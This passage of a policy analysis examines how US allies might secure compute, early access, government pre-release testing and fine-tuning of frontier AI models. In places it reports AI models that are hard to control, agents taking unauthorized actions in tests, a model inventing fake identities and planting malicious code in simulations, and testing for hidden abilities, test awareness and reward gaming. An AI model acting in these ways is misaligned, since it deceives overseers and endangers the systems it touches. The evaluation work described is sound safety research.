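More money cannot quickly fix this shortage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they feared AI demand would not last. By late 2025 TSMC was running its most sought-after production lines at or above planned capacity, in part by delaying maintenance. Its chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage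 could last until 2030.

According to CNAS, an AI company that runs short of computing capacity can tighten customers' limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product. Most of these would hurt an ally that buys through the API. Tighter limits reduce its capacity, a worse product weakens its access to the best models, and higher prices reduce how much it can buy on a fixed budget. A good contract would rule these out for the ally, and the developer would then have to cut back further on its other customers or its own research.

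In *Cut Off*, Leicht doubts that being a willing buyer will get an ally very far, because every additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, whereas a software company can serve another country at almost no extra cost. Leicht also expects little help from falling prices, since greater efficiency makes last year's capabilities cheap while the newest ones have become more expensive. An ally content with last year's model could worry much less about capacity, but it would give up much of what it wanted from privileged access.

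Leicht suggests that Washington might go further and give American companies first claim on American-produced tokens, much as the earlier GAIN Act proposal would have given them first refusal on chips. This is speculation, but the US government already has the legal power to give a buyer priority over others.

### American priority ratings

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders that serve national defense. The Commerce Department administers most industrial orders through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An agency gives a contract one of two ratings, DO or DX. Under the federal procurement rules in *Subpart 11.6*, DX orders come first, then DO orders, which all rank equally, then unrated orders. According to the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), a supplier must meet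 a rated order even if that makes it harder to fill unrated orders it accepted earlier.

Suppose the Pentagon placed a DO-rated order with an AI developer for two million tokens a second. The developer would first use its idle capacity. If that was not enough, it would have to take machines from unrated customers, such as a British ministry with reserved capacity. The ministry probably could not recover damages, because the Defense Production Act shields companies from liability for what they do to comply.

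Ratings are routine in military supply. The Defense Logistics Agency reports in *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* that it alone manages more than 300,000 rated orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a stricter condition in the law, under which the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in the civilian market. Officials plainly do not seek that finding for each order of fuel or spare parts, but they might have to if they wanted to redirect a large share of the country's AI computing. The 2026 shortage would help them make the case.

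Congress has been extending the Defense Production Act for only months at a time. The law lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress later extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a stopgap law, moves the expiry to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the stopgap on September 2, going by the dates in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

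Without another extension, ratings will therefore become unavailable for new contracts within days. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone concluded in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating.

A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but allow priority ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, and it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the bill passed, a chip shortage alone would no longer justify a rating.

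Allies can sometimes use the system too. The Pentagon has signed security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Britain. If the British Ministry of Defence needs something from an American company, it can ask the Pentagon to sponsor a rating for the order. A rated order moves ahead of unrated orders from American customers. In return, Britain encourages its own companies to put American defense orders first. These arrangements are not legally binding, and the Pentagon can refuse a request.

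There is no publicly known rated order for AI computing, or allied request for one. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but used a different part of it to make companies report large training runs. Nothing obvious prevents a rated order for AI, since the procurement rules refer to "materials, services, and facilities," and running a model for a customer looks like a service.

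A DO rating would be worth more to an ally than any commercial priority tier, because it would give the ally's orders the same priority as the Pentagon's ordinary ones. But those orders would have to support a defense or closely related program. In the example above, that might include officials at the Ministry of Defence and in cyber defense, but it would not include the far larger number who collect taxes and pay benefits. Those officials would be among the first to lose capacity if Washington began rating its own AI orders.

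### Who gets the newest models

Guaranteed capacity and priority do little for an ally that cannot get the model it wants. Since April 2026, developers have released their strongest cyber models to selected organizations first, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which began with a version of Mythos, and OpenAI does it through Daybreak. Leicht describes officials in allied capitals reading the first list of Glasswing partners and finding only American corporations.

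The two programs have treated allies differently. After Washington lifted the export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic resumed its plan to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos at that point but already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An ally that has agreements with two developers therefore has some protection if one refuses it access, though a decision in Washington could affect both.

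How much Washington controls the partner lists is in dispute. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. One said developers would need explicit government approval for their partners. Another person said Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of approving access.

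A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that companies take part in testing and meetings voluntarily and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The executive order Trump signed in June supports the official on the law. According to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026), the order requests access to models before trusted partners receive them and disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

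But practice that summer fits the anonymous sources' account better. The White House had approved the few American companies and organizations that first received GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, and the Miami Herald reported that OpenAI agreed to clear customers one at a time. Anthropic had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Most likely, developers can legally choose their partners but did not do so without Washington's consent for the most capable cyber models. It is less certain that this still held by December, because most of the evidence is from June and July.

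The rules that might settle the question are secret. In August, the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework under which the government can review a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework or the list of "trusted partners" who get the models early. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using tests that may be classified.

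In September, companies were eager for trusted-partner status, but nobody outside the administration seemed to understand how the program worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Until that is clear, an ally cannot safely sign a contract for early admission, because the developer may have privately agreed not to provide it.

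Some allied officials want a say before the rules are final. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed."

How soon an ally gets a new model depends on the wording of the contract. If it promises access "on general release," the ally must wait for the government's review to end, and then for as long as trusted partners have exclusive access. A total delay of two months would use up about a third of the lead that Epoch AI estimates closed models have over open-weight ones in cyber work. A promise of access on the same day as the first customer outside the developer would be better, but the ally would still depend on a release that might never happen.

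### Models that developers keep for themselves

Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI are both holding back models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

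If developers did that, a developer could keep a promise covering every released model while the ally fell further behind. The developer would keep using its best model to write code and improve the next one. Its government might also have access, since the August framework invites developers to hand over models before release. An ally that had given up training would have no comparable model of its own.

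A contract could cover the best model the developer uses internally, rather than the best one it sells. Developers would have good reason to refuse. If a model is hard to control, a careful company should not open it to half a million officials, and an ally that cares about safety should not want it to. Nolan writes that the August framework may restrict even the developer's own employees from using a model while the government reviews it.

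A more modest clause could require the developer to tell the ally that a stronger model exists, roughly how much stronger it is, and why the developer is withholding it. The ally still could not use the model, but it would know how much capability it was giving up by promising not to train.

### What API access replaces

When all three promises hold, an ally gets most of the capability and usage it would have had from training its own frontier model, probably at a fraction of the cost. But it gains no confidentiality, little technical knowledge and none of the income.

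When access ends, the ally also keeps little more than the answers it has received, the software it has built around the API and the habits of its staff. It can switch that software to an open-weight model fairly easily, but it then needs machines to run the model on. If the fallback is about as large as the model in the example, serving all 500,000 officials at the peak would again take roughly 10,000 H100s, which would be hard to get during a shortage.

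An ally could prepare for this by deciding in advance which tenth of the work has to continue. Running that tenth would take about 1,000 chips, fewer than a fifth of those already installed in Isambard-AI.

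## Early access for an ally's government testers

An ally can also ask to examine a model before it goes on sale. Its government testers then get some time to test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but its ministries can't use the model for ordinary work. Britain has the longest experience of this, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in November 2023.

### What testers get that customers do not

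Customers get the finished model on release day, with filters that block dangerous requests and terms of use that forbid hacking. Testers need an earlier version and permission to make the requests that the filters block. For some tests they also need a version with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a hacking task gets a low score, and testers may not be able to tell whether it lacked the skill. They test the filtered version separately to see how hard it is to get around the safeguards.

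Serious tests also use a lot of tokens. AISI allowed 100 million for each attempt at one simulated cyberattack and gave the model ten attempts, so this one test could use a billion. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. Any government could pay that. If an ordinary customer tried the same test, the filters would probably stop them before the test used that many tokens.

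Testers may also see the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before answering, which developers often hide from customers or summarize. The reasoning can show, for example, that the model has recognized that it is being tested. Internal documents, such as the developer's own test results, help testers decide where to look.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British defense think tank RUSI, uses three levels of access. The tests in the last column are partly inferred from what each level reveals.

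| Level | What testers can see or change | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, refusals and basic documentation | Measuring performance on dangerous tasks; trying to get around safeguards |
| AL2, grey-box | Also token probabilities, raw reasoning, some internal signals and the developer's test results; testers can fine-tune the model | Searching for hidden abilities; reading the reasoning for signs of deception |
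| AL3, white-box | Everything, including weights, training data and design documents | Tracing a behavior to its cause inside the model |

Suppose a model scores badly on questions about dangerous viruses. It may lack the knowledge or may have learned to withhold it, and testers with only black-box access would struggle to tell which. With grey-box access, they can briefly train the model on a few dozen correct answers to other questions. If its score then jumps, it probably already had the knowledge, because so few examples could not have taught it virology. With white-box access, testers can also study the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, for signs that the model represents its situation as a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

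A version with the safeguards off does not fit neatly into these levels. Testers can use it through an ordinary API, without seeing its internals, and still learn more about the model's dangers than they would from a filtered version with better documentation.

### Why developers limit access

More access also gives a thief or a careless tester more to work with. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk in what they call an Access–Risk Matrix. These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none:

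| What testers can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| See evaluation results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

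Even plain requests have one high rating, because an attacker would want any way around the safeguards that a tester finds. One such finding, from Amazon, led to the June shutdown. The right to change a model is the most dangerous overall. The last row also applies to the ally's own files, since a test report lists weaknesses that the developer may not have fixed yet.

Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend computers that testers cannot export anything from, logs of every session, security screening for staff, and credentials that expire automatically.

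The ratings are judgments, which the paper calls indicative. They draw on the views of 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The paper covers only companies and independent researchers, so its ratings apply to a body like AISI by analogy. A government has security-cleared staff and secure buildings, which should reduce the risk of an accident. But foreign states are also among the thieves developers fear most.

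### AISI's record up to the summer of 2026

In 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would jointly test advanced models, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, published by the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. The agreement was between governments, and developers could still decide whether to hand over a model. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focuses more on national security, but the two institutes still work together, for instance on a test of Kimi K3.

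AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its best-known test was of Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, in April 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag." Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

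The other test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

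AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

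OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In August, AISI's testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the laboratory.

### The exclusion in September and the reversal in October

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were again a single model with different safeguards. The *Financial Times* then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before the release, although comparable American organizations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that no developer had withheld a major model from AISI before. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety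 testing body*, makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had not done so before.

Named sources confirm the exclusion itself. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access.

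AISI could presumably still buy Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but it had lost the pre-release access and the version with looser safeguards that set a tester apart from a customer. METR, an outside evaluator, did test the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's published report on the model's tests. But the METR findings that Anthropic summarizes there concern the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its ability to break into networks.

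The evidence for why AISI was excluded is weaker. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior administration official, speaking anonymously, said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model." A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

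The official's account is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September. US agencies may have already finished with that model, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. On September 22 the two companies released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI apparently did not get these in advance either, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relies on Politico for this and could not get either company to confirm it.

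A rule that American agencies test first can easily deprive an ally of early access in practice. The August framework lets the US government take up to 30 days, and a developer that has waited a month will not want to wait again for the British. The ally's testers will get the model when everyone else does unless the two countries test at the same time or the developer agrees to a later release.

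On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Reuters could not get a response from the administration or the companies (The Straits Times (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. Asked whether this would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

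Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

### The models released in November

The November releases suggest that the reversal was real. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and listed a section headed "UK AISI Testing." Developers usually publish the system card with the model, so AISI very probably had Mythos 5.2 before its release. The section is in the card's part on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), not the part on hacking.

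It is less clear whether AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in the middle of the month. AISI published its results on December 1, so it could have done the tests after release. But it tested a version with the cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI must have given it more access than customers get.

AISI had built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes a company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). With 12 successes out of 12, its true success rate is probably above 70 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

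The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other developers' models in future. Eight months after an Anthropic model had set the record on The Last Ones, AISI had published results on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, only for OpenAI's models. The reason may have been scheduling, or Anthropic may again have been sharing its models for some tests and not yet for others.

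### What early access replaces

Early access to a model lets an ally's government warn hospitals and power companies before attackers have similar tools. Between April and December, models in AISI's tests went from occasional success against a weak network to repeated success against a much stronger one, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

AISI publishes many of its findings, so officials in Canada or Germany can read them too. Britain's own access lets it learn sooner and see details too sensitive to publish. The advice that followed the April tests was familiar: install security updates, control who has access, and keep logs. A hospital could have known to do these things without AISI, but the results gave it a better reason to do them quickly.

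Testers also acquire technical knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing first-rate technical staff into government despite lower pay than in industry. Its staff learn how to measure a frontier model and draw out its abilities, but they learn little about how to build one, because developers guard their training methods most closely. White-box access would teach them more. If Britain later decided to train its own model, AISI could test it well, but the government would have to find people elsewhere to train it.

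The third benefit is influence over safeguards. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A developer that learns of a vulnerability early can fix it, but AISI cannot require the fix or delay a release.

None of this lets the ally use the model for its own purposes. If a tester proves that Mythos can break into hospital networks, hospitals that want to check their own networks still don't have access to it. Narayan said in October that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. Such work needs a license to use a model, which testing rights do not include. Early access therefore provides part of the technical knowledge, one of the seven benefits of training, and very little of the other six. It adds a defensive benefit that ordinary API customers do not get, so it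 works better alongside API capacity than in place of it.

The developer can also withdraw early access very easily, by not sending the next model, and this breaks no contract if the arrangement is voluntary. The ally keeps its staff, its test ranges and what it has learned. On September 29, with the White House's request apparently still in force, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported new AISI findings about a model the institute had received earlier. In those simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. AISI can also study open-weight models as closely as it likes without asking anyone, though these are months behind the closed ones.

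### Whether skill protects access

Some people in Britain hoped that AISI was too useful to cut off, because anyone who excluded it would end up with less safe models. Developers and the US government both benefit when a capable outsider finds a flaw before criminals do. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

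In September, AISI's skills were not enough to secure it early access to Mythos 5.1. If the reports are right, a request was enough to keep AISI out, without the kind of order that Commerce had sent in June. Anthropic had METR and the US government to test the model, and released it without AISI. The harm from leaving AISI out was also easy to overlook. Hospitals and banks noticed at once when Fable 5 became unavailable in June, but the harm from a missing test appears only if the model later does something that the test would have caught.

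The quick reversal is the best evidence for the other side. AISI's usefulness may well have helped, but Narayan pointed to close work with Washington and a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, and the *Telegraph* reported that he had lobbied for the change. American policy was also changing more broadly. On October 9, two days before the *Telegraph*'s report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. With so many possible causes, nobody outside the two governments can tell how much AISI's skill contributed.

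Skilled testers probably make an ally's access worth restoring, but not hard to take away. That is less than an ally would want in return for giving up training its own models. Most allies could not count on even that much, because their testing bodies have less money than AISI, the best-funded government body of its kind. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, is more pessimistic. He called the exclusion "just the start of what is to come" and any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious." The November tests are evidence against the first of these claims, at least for now.

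### Voluntary and compulsory testing

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the September exclusion that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal duty would stop a developer from leaving AISI out for its own convenience. It would also make it easier for AISI to publish bad news, because a tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to soften its reports, though AISI does not seem to have done so in August.

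The case for voluntary access is that developers may share more with a partner than with an enforcer. The most revealing tests require raw reasoning, frank conversations with engineers and model versions without safeguards, and a company that faces penalties will want its lawyers to review all of these. Laws also change slowly, while AISI has had to replace its hardest cyber test within the year. And regulation can reduce goodwill in Washington. The American lawyer Preston Byrne argued that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less.

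The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities and to test them against attack. Under Article 92 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may also evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

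These powers were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission can use them to investigate when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it has complied, or when the Commission suspects a serious risk across the Union. They do not provide for routine examination of every model before release.

The Union's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to that. Developers that sign it promise to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources," including versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code does not define appropriate access. The Code also does not require external evaluators to be European public bodies, so a developer could probably satisfy much of this commitment by hiring an American organization such as METR.

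A testing law would also do little to help an ally if the supplier state blocked access. If Washington forbids Anthropic to share a model and London or Brussels demands it, Anthropic will almost certainly obey Washington, because its offices, staff and weights are in the United States. The ally can then fine the company or ban its models, but a ban would have the same effect on the ally's own hospitals and banks as the June order did. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so its threat would put less pressure on the company.

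European testers have so far had no better access than British ones. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after its release and after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 then either. The AI Act did little to secure even this access, because Anthropic had already offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, two months before the Commission's powers were due to apply.

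## The right to fine-tune

API customers and government testers use a model as its developer built it. An ally may want one that knows its legal terms, sorts documents into its own categories or writes well in its language. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen data, can teach a model to do these things. An ally without the weights has to send its data to the developer or a cloud company, which trains the model on its own computers.

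### Training a model the customer cannot see

Suppose a ministry wants to use Google Cloud to tune a model that sorts letters from the public into 40 categories. It would follow Google's guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Its staff prepare at least 100 to 500 examples, each pairing a letter with the right category, and upload them to Google's storage. They choose a base model, a region and a few settings, such as how many times the training goes through the examples. Google then trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights. The ministry gets a private endpoint, an address to which its software can send letters and get categories back.

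Microsoft sells a similar service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a fine-tuning job needs at least ten training examples, though hundreds or thousands work better, and takes minutes to hours. Microsoft then charges by the hour to host the tuned model, even if nobody uses it. Microsoft takes the model offline after 15 idle days, but the customer can deploy it again.

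The ministry in this example is using supervised fine-tuning, which works like pretraining on a tiny scale, except that the model learns to predict the supplied answers. It teaches a format, a set of categories or a tone well. It does less for reasoning because, as Google Cloud explains about its own version, the training leaves out the text a model writes while working through a problem.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the ally supplies prompts and a reward function, a program that scores answers, but no sample answers. As Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few dozen to a few hundred prompts can be enough. A tax authority could supply a program that checks whether the model has calculated a bill correctly. But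 if the program checks only the final figure, the model may learn to reach it by bad reasoning.

Continued training uses far more text, perhaps a national archive or decades of intelligence reports. The model learns to predict this text, as in pretraining, and can pick up a language or specialist field that a few hundred examples could not teach it. The self-service tools are not designed for this. They require examples formatted as conversations, and Microsoft limits each file to 512 megabytes, roughly 130 million tokens of English.

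None of this takes much computing power. For the model in the earlier examples, which uses 450 billion weights per token, three training passes over 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That would take about three chip-hours on H100s and cost less than $10 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Continued training on 40 billion tokens would take about 75,000 chip-hours and cost about $190,000. Staff, data preparation and failed attempts would cost much more, but an ally's main difficulty is finding a developer that will agree to do the training.

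### Why an adapter depends on the original model

Most tuning services train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. Microsoft does this with low-rank adaptation, a common method.

A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose one of them, *W*, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million numbers. It turns an input *x*, a list of 8,192 numbers, into an output *Wx* of the same length. A rank-16 adapter adds two thin matrices, *A* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns. The output becomes

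*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

*A* compresses the input to 16 numbers, and *B* expands those into a correction of 8,192 numbers. Each thin matrix has 131,072 numbers, so the adapter has 262,144, about 0.4 percent as many as *W*. Training changes only the adapter's numbers. *B* usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original.

Adapters need little extra hardware because the developer can keep one copy of the large model in memory and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests. If training changed all the weights, each customer would need a separate copy of the whole model and machines to hold it.

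But an adapter only corrects the output of *W*, so even if the developer sent the ally its adapter file, the ally could not use it without the base model. The file would not work in a different model either, even one with matrices of the same size, because the numbers at each position would mean something else.

### Which models customers can tune

Customers cannot tune the strongest models of late 2026 through any publicly listed service.

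OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. Under its published timetable, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that happens eight days later, on January 14. OpenAI gave three months' notice of those retirements, half the minimum it promises for generally available models. It says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

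Microsoft has been more accommodating. In May it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) refers to a 2025 promise to keep tuned models running after their base models retire. A tuned GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud may therefore keep running after December 11, when OpenAI plans to remove the original from its own API.

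Google is expanding its fine-tuning service, but only for its smaller Flash models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini 3 Flash models from October 19 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 20. The entries for the larger Gemini 4 models, released over the same weeks, do not mention tuning. Google charges 1.5 times the base price for using a tuned Gemini 3 model, and customers have been able to reserve capacity for one since November 4.

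Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API. *Anthropic Claude Fine-Tuning Patterns on Amazon Bedrock (2026)*, a guide by the software vendor CallSphere, describes Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Web Services, in a single Oregon region, as the only supported route. Amazon still listed that model for fine-tuning in July.

| Developer | Newest closed model found open to tuning | Who can tune it | Developer's latest top model |
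|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Customers that Microsoft approves | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Any cloud customer | Gemini 4 series (October–November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Amazon's customers | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

An ally that uses these services can fine-tune only older or smaller models. Only a negotiated right to fine-tune the newest models would be privileged access, and no developer is publicly known to have granted one to a foreign government.

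Customers who fine-tune a closed model can keep others from using the tuned version, but they cannot download it or run it on their own hardware. OpenAI has said since 2023 that customers own the data they send for fine-tuning and that it doesn't use that data to train other models. Microsoft reserves a tuned model for the customer that paid for it. Customers can delete their tuned models and copy them between accounts or regions within the same cloud.

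### Tuning compared with prompting and retrieval

The best-known attempt to tune a closed model for a national language was in South Korea. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes how OpenAI and SK Telecom spent several weeks tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. The quality of its summaries rose by 35 percent, its accuracy in recognizing what customers wanted by 33 percent, and satisfaction scores from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. These figures are the companies' own, and they compare the tuned model with plain GPT-4, so they don't show how much a better prompt alone would have achieved.

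OpenAI also trained a custom model on about 10 billion tokens of case law for Harvey, a legal software company, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time. But in May 2025 Harvey reported that seven general-purpose models were scoring higher on its legal benchmark than the first Harvey system it had tested. An ally that fine-tunes an old model can easily end up with a worse model than the newest one without tuning.

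A Greek public project shows what continued training can add when the weights are available. In 2024 the Athena Research Center trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight French model, on about 40 billion more tokens, mostly Greek. The model's average score on six Greek tests rose from 36.5 to 51.4 percent. The center also added Greek tokens to the model's vocabulary, which cut the average Greek word from 6.8 tokens to 1.5, so processing Greek text took much less computation. The commercial tuning services don't let customers change the vocabulary. Today's frontier models probably need far less help with Greek, so the same effort would now gain less.

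Retrieval usually works better than fine-tuning for supplying facts. In retrieval, software searches the ally's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In 2023 Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft tested both methods on questions about events more recent than the models' training data. Mistral 7B answered 48 percent correctly on its own and 88 percent with retrieval. Fine-tuning it on the same material raised its score only to 50 percent, or to 59 percent when the researchers trained it on several rewordings of each text.

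Fine-tuning and retrieval can also be combined. When another Microsoft team tested models on farming questions in 2024, fine-tuning added about six percentage points to accuracy and retrieval added about five more. Google's ready-made retrieval service does not support tuned Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *RAG Engine on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform supported models*. A ministry that wanted to use both methods with Gemini would have to build its own search system.

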